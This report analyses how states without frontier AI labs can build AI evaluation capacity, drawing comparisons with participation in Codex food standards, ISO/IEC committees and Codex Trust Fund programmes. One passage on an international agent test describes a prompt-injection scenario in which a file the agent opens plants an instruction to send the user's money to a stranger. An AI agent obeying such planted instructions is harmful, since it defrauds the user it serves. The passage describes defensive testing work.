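# Building AI Evaluation Capacity in States Without Frontier Labs

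## What AI evaluation is and which states lack the means to do it

AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model or system to establish what it can do, how safely it behaves and what risks it poses. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, test their own products, and a few governments have set up institutes that test them too. Most states have no frontier lab, and many also lack the money, computing power and specialists to test what foreign companies sell them.

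In July 2025 Kenya's AI safety institute joined eight others in a joint test of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. Kenyan staff wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running a model. Whether Kenya influenced the test or became better able to check a model itself depends on what an evaluation consists of and who controls each part.

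The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) carried out the joint test. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya (the only African member), South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The British government, which became coordinator at the same time, attributed the change to "evolving priorities" in its press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The Network has published three joint tests. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for evaluators, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*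 (2026).

### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation starts when someone picks a harm or capability to measure. The Network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), asks evaluators to define it precisely before they run anything, because the definition limits what they can later claim from the results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for the agent test, half of which covered fraud and the leakage of sensitive information, and the other half cybersecurity. The testers chose fraud partly because criminals already use AI to write phishing emails. They then chose situations in which an agent might do damage. In some, a user asks outright for something harmful. In others, the user makes an innocent request, but a file the agent opens while carrying it out contains a planted instruction to send the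 user's money to a stranger.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to test a model or a system built on one. The Singapore AI Safety Institute points out in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that people encounter AI through applications, while much of the research has focused on the underlying models.

Seah and colleagues took most of their tasks from public collections and rewrote many of them, such as by turning a question of the form "how can I do this" into an order to do it. They wrote simulated tools for the agent to call, which made the tests somewhat less realistic but meant that no agent could defraud a real person by accident. The fraud set had 79 tasks, ten of them from Kenya. Institutes then translated everything from English into eight languages, and native speakers checked the result. Translating the tools was harder than translating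 the tasks, because someone had to decide which parts of the code a Japanese or Kenyan programmer would write in their own language.

An evaluator can skip most of this by borrowing an existing test, and the Network assumes in its guidance that newcomers will. It warns them that a test may be "saturated," meaning that the best models all score too high for it to distinguish between them, or contaminated, meaning that its questions are in a model's training data. A borrower also takes on somebody else's idea of which harms matter.

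To run a model, the evaluator must choose the wording of the prompts, the model's settings and the number of repeats, all of which can change the score. A badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak. Evaluators therefore experiment with prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do, a process they call capability elicitation. Because they may tune the prompts to the same questions they will report on, the Network advises splitting the questions into three sets: two to five to inspect by hand, about 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final set beforehand. The choice of hosting company also matters, since two hosts may serve the same model with different abilities. This work takes computing time, and an institute that doesn't run the model makes none of these choices. In the agent test, Singapore ran the fraud and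 leakage tasks on its own platform, Moonshot, and France and South Korea ran variations of their own.

Scoring turns the model's behaviour into numbers. Seah and colleagues divided the number of tasks that human reviewers marked as a pass by the total. What counts as a pass is a matter of judgment. An agent given a malicious request passed only if it refused outright, so partly carrying out the harm was a fail. But when an innocent request came with a planted instruction, refusing the whole job was also a fail, so the test penalised uselessness as well as harm. Reading thousands of transcripts is slow, so evaluators often use another language model as an automated judge. Seah and colleagues used two such judges and compared them with the human reviewers. Their discrepancy rate is the number of tasks on which human and judge disagreed, divided by the number of tasks the humans could label.

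Someone then has to interpret the score. *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, because the model might do better or worse on a different set of similar questions. A rival that scores 87 may therefore be no better, but a procurement official who sees only the two scores would probably buy it.

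The last step is publication. The Canadian post says evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainties and any conflict of interest, with enough detail for others to repeat the work where feasible. It also says they should withhold dangerous technical content, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and a large share of the test questions, because developers may otherwise train on them. A state that hopes to check another evaluator's result may need exactly this withheld material. The post allows evaluators to share some of it privately with trusted bodies, including members of the Network.

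These steps need not all happen in one institution. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four arrangements for building tests: governments build them themselves, work with contractors, fund outsiders through grants, or leave the work to AI companies. The Network's guidance covers the steps from choosing an objective to debugging, but not how to build a new test or interpret the results. A new institute that follows it closely could competently run other people's tests, but would still need outside help to write one about, say, mobile-money fraud.

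### No frontier lab, or no resources

Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya all lack a frontier lab. Only Kenya is also a lower-resource state, meaning a low- or middle-income country with little computing power, money or specialist staff for AI evaluation. The two conditions cause different problems. A state without a frontier lab depends on foreign companies for access to the leading models, largely on those companies' terms, and a bigger budget alone does not change the terms. A lower-resource state struggles to evaluate even a model that anyone may download, because the work requires money for processors and people who know how to use them.

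Comparing the four countries is a rough way to test whether poverty or the lack of a frontier lab explains weak evaluation capacity. Adan and colleagues recorded the role of every member institute in the Network's three joint tests. Singapore led and ran models in all three, and Australia ran models in two. Canada and Kenya are the only members with no documented model run in any of them. Adan and colleagues conclude that national income alone does not explain the divide. The lack of a lab cannot fully explain it either, because Singapore ran models without one.

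That is right as far as the documents go, but a missing record may mean different things for Canada and Kenya. Adan and colleagues accept that either country may have specialised by agreement, and they read "not documented" as unreported rather than absent. Canada could presumably have paid for the computing time, but nobody has shown that Kenya could. The comparison also covers only four countries, which differ in much besides labs and money, so it is better suited to ruling out explanations than to proving one.

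The resources needed for AI evaluation include more than hardware. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. But they also describe a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound software that used scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. All the analysis still took place in Spain. The hospitals lacked the expertise, institutional backing and authority to run the study.

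The Network says in its guidance that what an institute should do when it lacks the resources for every step is still an open question. According to AISI's summary, France's national institute proposes that an institute first work out which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision, then begin with a light test and go deeper only if that turns something up.

### Who designs the test and who controls the machines

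Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of power over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, which harms count, and how to score and analyse the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

Uhura, a test of science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, is their clearest example of different organizations holding design authority and infrastructure authority. Masakhane, an African community of language researchers, had design authority. It designed the test, translated the questions and published the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic had infrastructure authority over the testing of their models, which Masakhane could reach only through the companies' online services, relying on free credits from OpenAI. Either company could have ended the testing of its own models by withdrawing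 access.

Design authority has two levels. An institute with framework authority decides what counts as harm, which measures and automated judges to use, and how to analyse the results. An institute with content authority supplies tasks, data or languages within a framework that others have set. Kenya had some content authority in the agent test because it supplied fraud tasks, but the lead institutes supplied the scoring instruments. In the same exercise, the EU's AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed.

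In judging infrastructure authority, Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder cannot take it back at will during the funded period, and a company's credits as partial control at best. Treating a grant this way is defensible for a single project but generous for a national institute, which has to test new models year after year and would lose its computing power when the grant ran out, just as it would if a company cancelled its credits.

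### Shaping, verifying and nominal participation

Shaping a standard means changing its content by proposing work, supplying data, drafting or objecting, and does not include voting for or accepting a finished text. Verifying means using tests, either one's own or others one has good reason to trust, to establish that a model meets a standard. Nominal participation is formal membership, attendance or credit that changes neither the content of a standard or test nor a state's ability to check results.

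An outsider can look for evidence that a state shaped a text or could verify a result. A state that shaped a text may have proposed the work, contributed data to the draft, or asked for changes in wording that appear in later drafts. A state can verify a result if it can rerun the test, which requires the tasks, the scoring instructions, the same version of the model and the computing power to run it. Otherwise, it needs a published account good enough to justify trusting whoever did rerun the test. If a state is listed as a member but there is no such evidence, its participation was probably nominal.

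The Network's guidance shows some American influence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published its own draft on evaluation practice, AI 800-2, for comment until the end of March 2026. In February, NIST (2026) stated that the consensus emerging among Network members reflected many of its AI centre's efforts, including that draft, and that the centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network. The finished guidance supports NIST's claim of influence. It cites AI 800-2 as the most notable document it builds on and draws on it for principles of test design.

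Public records also show contributions from states without a frontier lab. Australia contributed through its institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), and Singapore and Canada wrote two of the posts that accompanied the guidance. AISI's announcement lists no post by Kenya, though Kenya may have commented on drafts without any public record of it.

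By the same signs, Kenya's part in the agent test was more than nominal. The test used ten of Kenya's tasks, which added risks that Kenyan staff had chosen. There is no sign that Kenya did any verification. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the test or reuse the tools it had helped build. They recorded authorship credit separately from independence because being credited for a test does not equip a state to conduct one.

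### Codex and the comparison with food

The Network is two years old, too young to show how poorer members fare in the long run. Food safety has a much longer record. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) sets international food standards under two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization. They established it in 1961–62, according to FAO's edition of the Codex procedural manual.

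A Codex standard begins with a proposal, usually from a national government or a Codex committee. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts* describes the next steps. The proposer writes a discussion paper on what the text should achieve and a project document with a timetable and a priority. An executive committee advises the Commission, which decides whether to go ahead. The secretariat then arranges a draft and circulates it for comment, and the Commission adopts the text, sometimes several years after the proposal. The procedure has eight steps and two rounds of comments, although members can drop the second round at step five, as FAO explains.

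Members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission can join working groups, send written comments and speak at meetings, under rules set out in its *Information for delegates*. A delegation generally speaks once on an issue, for a minute or two. Comments that miss the deadline usually circulate only in their original language, and other members may not have time to consider them fully. Committees work by consensus, and the full Commission votes on a standard only when consensus has failed. Much of the opportunity to change a text therefore comes before the meeting, which favours governments with staff at home who can read a draft and respond on time.

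Codex texts are voluntary until a country writes them into its own law, but trade rules still give them force. Article 3 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* says members "shall base" their food safety measures on international standards where these exist. An annex names Codex as the relevant body for food, as the WTO's guide to the agreement notes. A measure that conforms to such a standard is presumed to comply with the agreement, and members may set stricter rules under certain conditions. A government that copies a Codex limit is therefore fairly safe from a trade complaint, while one that goes further may have to defend its rule. Johanson's *The SPS Agreement of the World Trade Organization* cites WTO rulings as evidence that the standards carry weight in disputes. A country that takes no part in drafting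 a standard may later have its exports or import rules judged against it.

Governments face similar problems with food and AI. They have to judge products that foreign companies made, that their citizens already use and that their own laboratories may not be able to test. In both cases, an international body describes what a good product or a good test looks like, and members with data and specialists can contribute more to the text than members without them. The Codex Trust Fund has roughly tested two remedies, first paying for delegates from poorer countries to attend meetings and later funding capacity projects in those countries instead. No treaty gives the Network's guidance the backing that the WTO gives Codex, which is one reason to test the comparison before relying on it.

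Codex has also kept six decades of project documents, written comments, and meeting reports that the delegates themselves adopt. But the reports do not usually name the delegations whose views they summarise, so it is much easier to find out who attended a meeting than who changed the text.

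## Attendance records from standard-setting bodies

Codex committees attach a list of participants to their reports. Klotz (2018), in *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius*, used these lists to work out who attended Codex meetings from 1963 to 2015. Klotz downloaded 871 reports from 43 committees and counted the delegates by hand, because the files' layouts varied too much for software to do it. The dataset covers 196 states, 327 non-governmental organizations and 56 intergovernmental ones.

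Klotz examined whether Codex became more political after 1995, when the SPS Agreement gave its standards weight in trade disputes. Governments have more reason to send people to the committee that writes a standard if that standard can help decide whether their country's beef gets into a foreign market. The attendance counts are consistent with this. An average of 74 states a year took part before 1995 and 144 a year afterwards, while the number of state delegates rose from 974 to 2,449.

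Each state sent an average of about 13 delegates a year across all committees before 1995, and about 17 after. A person who attended four meetings presumably counts four times, so 17 delegates may be only four or five people.

On these averages, twice as many states took part and each sent more people. But Klotz's plot of how delegates were spread across states shows that the gap between large and small delegations grew considerably, especially after 1995. The average can hide this gap. If 20 states filled 80 seats each in a year, for example, the other 124 states would share 849 seats, or just under seven apiece, and the average would still be 17. Some real delegations were certainly large. The United States sent an average of 14 people to each session of the full Commission and 12 to each meeting of the food hygiene committee, so one of each was enough to put it above the average of 17.

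Klotz then ranked states by how central they were to the network of committees, which depends mainly on how many committees a state attended. The ten most central states, all of them rich, were the United States (by far), the Netherlands, Australia, France, Switzerland, Canada, Germany, Great Britain, Sweden and Denmark. But the ranking averages over the whole period, so it probably favours countries that joined early and may understate how active Brazil or China had become by 2015.

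Klotz expected powerful exporters to become more central after 1995 and the network to become more centralised around them, but overall centralisation hardly changed. Klotz suggests this may be because the measure reflects the number of committees a state attended and ignores how many people it sent. Codex therefore looks about as concentrated as before when measured by committee attendance, but considerably more unequal when measured by delegation size.

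Some of the biggest delegations came from outside government. An association of agrochemical manufacturers sent an average of ten people to the committee on pesticide residues, more than any state.

The paper is a preliminary descriptive draft for a conference poster session, and Klotz leaves measuring the WTO's effect to later work. Comparing averages before and after 1995 couldn't isolate that effect, because attendance at several committees was already rising during the trade negotiations that began in 1986. New states also formed over the period, and Codex created new committees, so there were more meetings to attend.

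### Decision making and decision shaping

In November 2009 FAO decided to review how developing countries took part in setting standards for food and plant health, and hired four consultants to do it. *Options for enhancing developing country participation in Codex and IPPC activities*, by Slorach, Kedera and colleagues, drew on visits to ten countries in West Africa, East Africa and Latin America, and on a Codex analysis of attendance from 2000 to 2008.

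Developing countries far outnumbered industrialised ones at sessions of the full Commission, which treats silence as acceptance when it adopts a standard. Slorach and colleagues conclude that developing countries already play a very important role in decision making but a much smaller one in "decision shaping," because industrialised countries supply most of the scientific information behind the standards and most of the experts who assess the risks.

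The first half of that conclusion seems too strong. Where silence counts as consent, a majority could block a text by objecting, but a headcount doesn't show that anyone tried. The second half is better supported because it rests on who supplies the evidence used in drafts.

Developing countries' attendance also looks worse in the smaller meetings where much of the drafting happens. In the committees on general subjects, such as labelling and hygiene, between 60% and 70% of industrialised members attended, compared with 17% of developing members in 2000–2003 and between 25% and 27% in 2006–2008. At separate working groups in 2008, attendance was between 30% and 45% for industrialised members and under 10% for developing ones. Developing countries outnumbered industrialised ones in the general committees from 2004 onwards, but only because there are so many more of them.

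Slorach and colleagues list more than a dozen obstacles without ranking them. The most common were weak political awareness, limited resources, poor channels for information, gaps in staff skills, language, and out-of-date laws. Two others better explain why a country can attend regularly and still have very little influence. Many countries lacked the laboratories and staff to produce data to support their positions, and many had no qualified experts with time to serve on the scientific panels that advise Codex.

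A country might want Codex to allow slightly more of a pesticide on mangoes because its farmers cannot grow them with less. Its delegate can object to the draft limit, but the committee will want measurements of how much pesticide remains on the fruit. Without a laboratory, the country has no measurements to offer, even if it sends a second delegate.

As a short-term fix, Slorach and colleagues suggest that countries able to collect food samples but not analyse them team up with countries that have good laboratories. Kenya's part in the Network's agent test followed a similar division of labour. This gets local material into the process, but the country with the laboratory still does the analysis.

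Developing countries also often gave lack of travel funds as a main reason for not attending, and Slorach and colleagues credit the Codex Trust Fund with much of the rise in attendance after 2004. Some countries complained that committees ignored written comments from absent members. If that is true, attending is valuable regardless of what the delegate contributes. However, Slorach and colleagues suggest that some of the complaints reflect disappointment that a committee had considered a comment and rejected it.

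All of this applies to some developing countries more than others. Some of the larger food exporters already supplied data and started new work. Brazil had proposed work on Brazil nuts, Paraguay on a sweetener, and Ghana on foods for older infants.

### The committees that write AI standards

Outside the food sector, most international technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, which choose which committees to join. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) surveyed 116 of these bodies about their participation in 2024.

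| Countries' income group | Bodies surveyed | ISO and IEC committees joined | Delegates sent to ISO committee meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 20 | 9 |
| Lower-middle | 28 | 41 | 14 |
| Upper-middle | 34 | 125 | 65 |
| High | 41 | 228 | 525 |

High-income countries joined about 11 times as many committees as low-income countries and sent 58 times as many delegates, so counting memberships alone misses most of the gap. The World Bank Group's *Who Writes the Rules?* gives the committee figures as averages per country, and the delegate figures are presumably averages too.

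The low-income row also illustrates nominal participation well. A standards body that belongs to 20 committees but sends only nine people to meetings in a year probably misses many of those committees' meetings, even though the delegate count excludes the IEC. Only 13 low-income bodies responded, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to which bodies replied. According to the World Bank's *International standards proliferate reshaping global economy* (2025), developing countries often don't take part because they lack the resources and expertise.

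ISO and the IEC share a committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its participating members are expected to vote on drafts, while observing members can follow the work and comment. The committee had 22 participating members in 2019. ISO counted 31 in December 2020, along with 16 observing members. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating and 26 observing members by September 2025, and puts the share of developing countries at about a third.

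A third of 75 members is about 25 countries, a respectable number for a technical committee. But the plan doesn't break them down by income, and "developing" can cover China as well as Malawi. It also doesn't separate voting members from observers, which matters in practice. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025), listed South Africa and Zimbabwe as participating members for its May 2025 meeting, but Ethiopia and Rwanda only as observers.

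The people who run SC 42 come from a much narrower group of countries. The business plan lists 19 posts: the chair, the committee manager, and the convenors and secretaries of the working groups. The United States and Ireland hold four each, Japan three and the United Kingdom two. Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa and Switzerland have one each. Of these ten countries, only China and South Africa are not high-income, and ISO's committee on language, SC 42's partner in a joint group, supplied the South African convenor. Both convenors of the joint group on testing AI systems, the group closest to AI evaluation, are British. The chair, Wael Diab, is an American who has led the committee since it began and will stay until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

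Editors matter at least as much as convenors, because they turn the comments on a draft into the next version. In 2020 SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Four of the projects had editors from the United Kingdom, two from Germany, two from France, and one each from Japan, China and India. These appointments are six years old and may no longer be representative. Still, the Indian editor, who was in charge of a standard on managing big data analytics, shows that someone from a lower-middle-income country can fill the role.

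Ireland has no frontier lab, yet it holds four leadership posts, as many as the United States. Lacking a lab therefore doesn't keep a country out of the leadership, though Ireland does have money and specialists.

Convenors and editors are supposed to serve the whole committee, not their own country, so holding a post does not amount to control over the text. Post-holders do see drafts early and have a say in how the work proceeds. The business plan describes the officers and editors as the leadership team that carries out the work programme.

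The same plan describes diversity of participation as a 2024 challenge that the committee has resolved. Part of the evidence it cites is 15% growth in membership, which it says "brings in new perspectives." That may be true, but the plan gives no example of a new member's perspective changing a standard.

### From attendance to influence

Absence is easier to interpret than attendance. A state that sent nobody to the meetings or working groups and filed no comments almost certainly did not shape the text, unless it acted through a bloc. The European Union, for example, agrees its position on Codex drafts in advance, which Slorach and colleagues regard as an advantage in negotiations. A Danish official who says nothing at the meeting may have argued for that position in Brussels a month earlier.

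Delegation size is also hard to interpret because hosting a committee makes it easier to send more people. Germany sends an average of nine delegates to the nutrition committee, which Klotz reads as a sign that it has the most influence there, but Germany also hosts that committee, so its officials can attend without a long flight. Canada hosts the labelling committee, to which it sends 14 people, and the United States hosts the one on food hygiene. Hosting does bring influence, since the host country supplies the chair, but the extra delegates may be a by-product of hosting. Even a large delegation normally speaks only once on an issue, so extra delegates probably help mainly by letting the team read every document and talk to other delegations between sessions.

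Taking part in drafting an agreement is also different from signing it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) examines the role of countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania in AI agreements. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate and draft the Council of Europe's AI convention, but none had signed it by July 2025. They may have had more influence on the convention than some of its signatories.

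Okolo and Raji argue that such countries should have a significant role in starting agreements, rather than staying out or only signing texts that others have finished. This is the right standard for judging participation. But their evidence for how far countries meet it is largely about who negotiated, attended or adhered, so it has the same problem as Klotz's.

At an event in March 2026, Codex Secretary Sarah Cahill called consistent participation "the single strongest predictor" of whether a country can have an impact on Codex standards, according to FAO's *High-level event explores standards as a catalyst for economic growth*. FAO's account includes no data to support this. Cahill is well placed to see which countries influence the standards, so the remark deserves some weight, but it is one official's impression.

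Cahill's remark is probably right as a prediction. Someone who knew only how regularly each country had attended could make a decent guess at which ones had changed the texts. But Cahill was answering a question about how African countries can contribute more, and as advice the remark depends on a stronger claim, that attending more would cause a country to gain influence.

Much of the causation could run the other way. Klotz hypothesizes that governments send more people when they have more at stake, which would make attendance a result of their existing interests. The active exporters that Slorach and colleagues describe had strong commercial reasons to avoid unnecessarily strict standards, and data to support their case. They would presumably have attended anyway, and might have been influential even with half as many delegates.

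A well-run office at home could also produce both attendance and influence. Ghana went to Codex meetings often, sometimes sending three to five people when most of its neighbours sent two, and it proposed the work on foods for older infants. Slorach and colleagues link frequent attendance in West Africa to energetic national committees and contact points (the offices that handle Codex business), and cite Ghana's as a good example. An office that can organise a delegation can also write a proposal, so Ghana might still have got the work started if it had kept the office and halved its travel.

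Testing Cahill's claim properly would require a record of influence as well as attendance. Klotz's dataset records which committee adopted, revised or amended each of 358 standards, but not which country asked for the change. A researcher could sample those standards, trace each country's written requests through successive drafts, and check whether a country got more of its requests accepted after it began attending regularly. Comparing each country with its own past would control for some of the differences between countries such as Canada and Benin. However, a country might start attending just as it opens a new laboratory, which could also make its requests more successful.

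The Codex Trust Fund offers a rougher test, because it raised attendance by paying for travel and did not first require countries to have better data. Slorach and colleagues found that six years after the fund began operating, developing countries still had only a small part in shaping standards. This is evidence against the idea that attendance is enough, but weaker evidence against Cahill, who spoke of consistent participation. Slorach and colleagues list frequent changes of delegate and poor knowledge of how Codex works among the obstacles, and delegates who are replaced every year have little chance to learn the procedure or find allies. Some standards also take several years to write, so six years may have been too short to see much effect.

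Regular attendance probably helps countries that have something to contribute, and does much less for those that don't. SC 42 may provide a further test. About half of the 250 or so people at its main meetings now join online, which removes much of the cost of travel. If that cost was the main obstacle, experts from poorer members should start becoming editors and convenors within a few years. If those members mainly lack data and specialists, the membership could keep growing while the same few countries write the drafts.

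## Evaluations of programmes that fund and train delegates

The first Codex Trust Fund was based on the theory that poorer countries missed Codex meetings because they couldn't afford to go, and would take part if somebody paid for their delegates to travel. UN News' *$40 million UN trust fund to help poor countries food safety forum* gave the cost of meetings and working groups as the reason many developing countries had not fully participated. FAO and WHO hoped to raise the $40 million over 12 years.

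Donors and recipients had "sometimes conflicting wishes" for the fund, and the group that designed it revised the eligibility rules to balance them, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Trust Fund for Participation of Developing Countries in Codex Standard-Setting Procedures*. Some donors also asked for the fund to cover training, and a WHO representative told the Commission that it would, according to FAO. The fund began work in March 2004, after contributions reached $500,000, a little over 1% of the target. The Commission's *FAO/WHO Trust Fund for Enhanced Participation in Codex* shows that members were already urging FAO and WHO to seek other sources of money, such as foundations.

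### Paying for travel

From 2004 to 2015, the Codex Trust Fund helped 2,359 participants from developing and transition economies attend Codex meetings, or about 197 a year, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*. Klotz counted an average of 2,449 state delegates a year after 1995, so if both figures count a person once per meeting, the fund supported roughly 8% of them. One funded delegate is a big change for a country that would otherwise send nobody, but the fund was far too small to close the gap between countries that send one person and countries that send 14.

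The fund also raised only 45% of its target, or $18 million from 15 member states, according to *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children*, a study of the Codex nutrition committee. If the fund had spent all of that on travel, each funded trip would have cost about $7,600. The true figure must be lower, because the fund paid for other things too.

The number of funded participants is an output, meaning something a programme delivers directly. It does not show how many more people attended because of the fund. If a ministry had already set aside money to send two officials to a meeting in Rome and the fund pays for them instead, the fund can report two supported participants. The ministry can spend its money on something else, but attendance is unchanged. This can't have happened everywhere, since Slorach and colleagues credited the fund with much of the rise in developing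 countries' attendance. Some of the 2,359 participants would probably have come anyway, but nobody can tell how many from the total alone.

The training figures are even less informative, because they don't measure whether participants learned to draft comments that a committee would take seriously. Codex Alimentarius says in one place that the fund trained over 1,200 people and in another that over 1,100 took part in its courses and workshops, a minor difference that may be a matter of definition.

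Delegates also missed meetings for reasons other than money. At the Commission's 2013 session, Nigeria reported that it had missed a committee meeting in Budapest that March because it could not get a visa. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report* (2013) also shows that the fund had begun to pay for more than travel and training. The fund supported a project to measure mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce, in sorghum, and the committee on contaminants needed the results to decide whether sorghum should have its own limits. Another project brought countries together to develop practical examples of how to set microbiological limits for food.

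The sorghum project addressed the lack of data that Slorach and colleagues had identified, which paying for travel can't fix. Through this project, the first trust fund built some capacity as well as paying for travel, so comparing it with the second fund does not cleanly separate the two approaches.

### The 2015 evaluation

The final evaluation of the first fund ran from June 2014 to February 2015 (WHO, 2025). It was meant to assess how the fund worked and what it had achieved, and to inform discussions about what should come next. According to *Public health round-up* (2015) in WHO's bulletin, the main finding was that the fund had substantially increased participation in Codex activities.

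That finding is believable if participation means attendance, which was already rising when Slorach and colleagues studied it. But WHO's summary doesn't distinguish attending a meeting from speaking at it, or from getting a draft changed.

Catherine Mulholland, who managed the fund at WHO, told the bulletin that paying for delegates had acted as a "catalyst" by exposing them to the Codex process and highlighting its importance for their countries. This theory is more ambitious than the fund's original one, in which attendance lasts only as long as someone pays for it. If Mulholland is right, officials return home and persuade their ministries that Codex is worth paying for, so at least some of the attendance should continue after the fund's support ends.

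The evaluation finished ten months before the fund closed in December 2015, so it could not observe what countries did afterwards. At best, it could have followed countries that had already stopped drawing on the fund. Malaysia, for example, had given up its right to support by 2013, although it was still eligible, and had decided to become a donor. But a government that can afford to donate can also afford to pay for its delegates' travel, so Malaysia's later attendance would be a poor guide to Malawi's.

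Two studies of the nutrition committee offer some evidence about later years. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* found that richer countries sent more delegates to the committee's meetings from 2015 to 2019, and that low-income countries had little representation. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* found that 134 of the 189 Codex members attended between 2009 and 2019, and that middle- and high-income countries participated more.

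Neither study tests the fund's effect. The gap might have been wider without it, and attendance, which was low after 2015, might have fallen from an earlier peak or always have been low. The studies also cover only one of many committees, and it is unusual because baby-food manufacturers take a close interest in it. They do show that after about 12 years of travel support, representation there was still far from equal.

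The evaluation's influence on the next fund is also unclear. At the 2013 session, one delegation asked for the results to be available before members discussed a successor. A WHO representative said that FAO and WHO had already started brainstorming and hoped to present their proposals and the evaluation together in 2015. The Commission approved the new fund in July 2015, five months after the evaluation ended, which left little time to redesign the fund around the findings.

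### From plane tickets to national committees

The second fund began in January 2016 and was to run until 2027. Mulholland said it would address barriers inside countries: national Codex bodies that barely functioned, a lack of political and economic support, and poor understanding of how Codex works and how a country can benefit from it. Slorach and colleagues had described similar obstacles several years earlier.

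These barriers help explain why funding another trip might achieve very little. A delegate needs a position to argue for. To produce one, the agriculture ministry, the health ministry and the food exporters would typically have to read a draft, notice that it affects them and agree on a reply before the deadline. If there is no committee in which they can do that, the delegate arrives in Rome without a position.

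Countries applied to the Codex Trust Fund for multi-year projects instead of travel tickets. WHO's summary of the fund's 2020 annual report describes one round of applications a year and support for up to three years. The first four recipients were Ghana, Kyrgyzstan, Madagascar and Senegal. The fund helped them create a website and a procedural manual, train members of the national committee, and turn Codex standards into national law, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Trust Fund applications open for third round* (2018). The fund's secretariat screened each application before a technical group reviewed it.

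Choosing countries by competition may make help hardest to get for those with the weakest offices, because an office that can write a convincing three-year plan is already working fairly well. The early choices give some reason to worry about this. Ghana already had one of the better Codex offices in West Africa. India, one of ten countries in the second round, had given money to the first fund, and an Indian official was chairing the Commission in 2013. But the second round also included Burkina Faso, Guinea, Mali and Nepal, so the fund did reach some much poorer countries.

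The fund eventually started 43 projects involving 62 countries, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund*. Some were joint projects, such as one for El Salvador and Guatemala. FAO and WHO had intended to support every eligible country at least once. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* gives the number of eligible countries as 104. If that number stayed about the same, the fund reached around 60% of them.

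The original budget was $3.3 million a year, almost exactly the annual target that the first fund had missed. Over 12 years, that comes to about $380,000 for each of the 104 countries, before running costs. That could pay for training, meetings and some sampling, but not for equipping a modern laboratory and staffing it for long.

Codex Alimentarius says that the projects improved national capacity and made officials more aware of Codex, and that poorer countries then participated more in proposing work, presenting national positions and submitting data. These are much better measures than the number of funded trips. A country that submits data on its own crops, for example, gives the committee evidence that might change the text.

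But the account comes from the organisation whose programme it describes, and it gives no figures for any of these gains. A reader can't tell whether five countries or 50 submitted data for the first time. The fund also published country stories, including one in which Burkina Faso's former Codex contact point describes the benefits of the country's project. It also put online a collection of manuals and other products that governments had agreed to share as examples. This material is useful to an official in Benin who wants to see what a good manual looks like, but less useful for estimating how often projects succeed, because governments have little reason to share manuals that nobody used.

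Most of the second fund's work is also too recent to show whether national committees keep meeting after the funding ends. The fund was still supporting over 30 projects in early 2024, according to FAO's *National Codex Committee of Cabo Verde analyses progress*. It started only 43 in total, so at most a dozen could have finished by then.

### Depending on donors

The second fund seems to have wound down before its planned end in 2027. It was still supporting workshops through the second half of 2025, including in Tanzania, South Sudan and Uzbekistan. By 2026, however, Codex Alimentarius was describing the fund in the past tense, noting that it "was fully reliant on donor funding" but giving no closing date.

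Codex had plenty of warning that this could happen. In 2013 Lithuania, speaking for the EU countries at the session, pointed out that EU members had provided almost 70% of the first fund's money and asked others to contribute. The Commission's chairperson noted the request, which members had also made when the fund opened nine years earlier. India and Malaysia had begun to contribute by 2013, but the fund still depended on a few European aid budgets, which governments tend to cut together when money is tight.

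Industry was the other obvious source, but WHO accepted no commercial money for standard-setting, as a legal representative explained in a related 2013 discussion about paying for scientific advice. Foundations could pay for capacity building. Some delegations wanted to consider private funding with safeguards for independence. The WHO representative preferred to strengthen funding from the core budgets of FAO and WHO, partly because those budgets might shrink if an outside source appeared.

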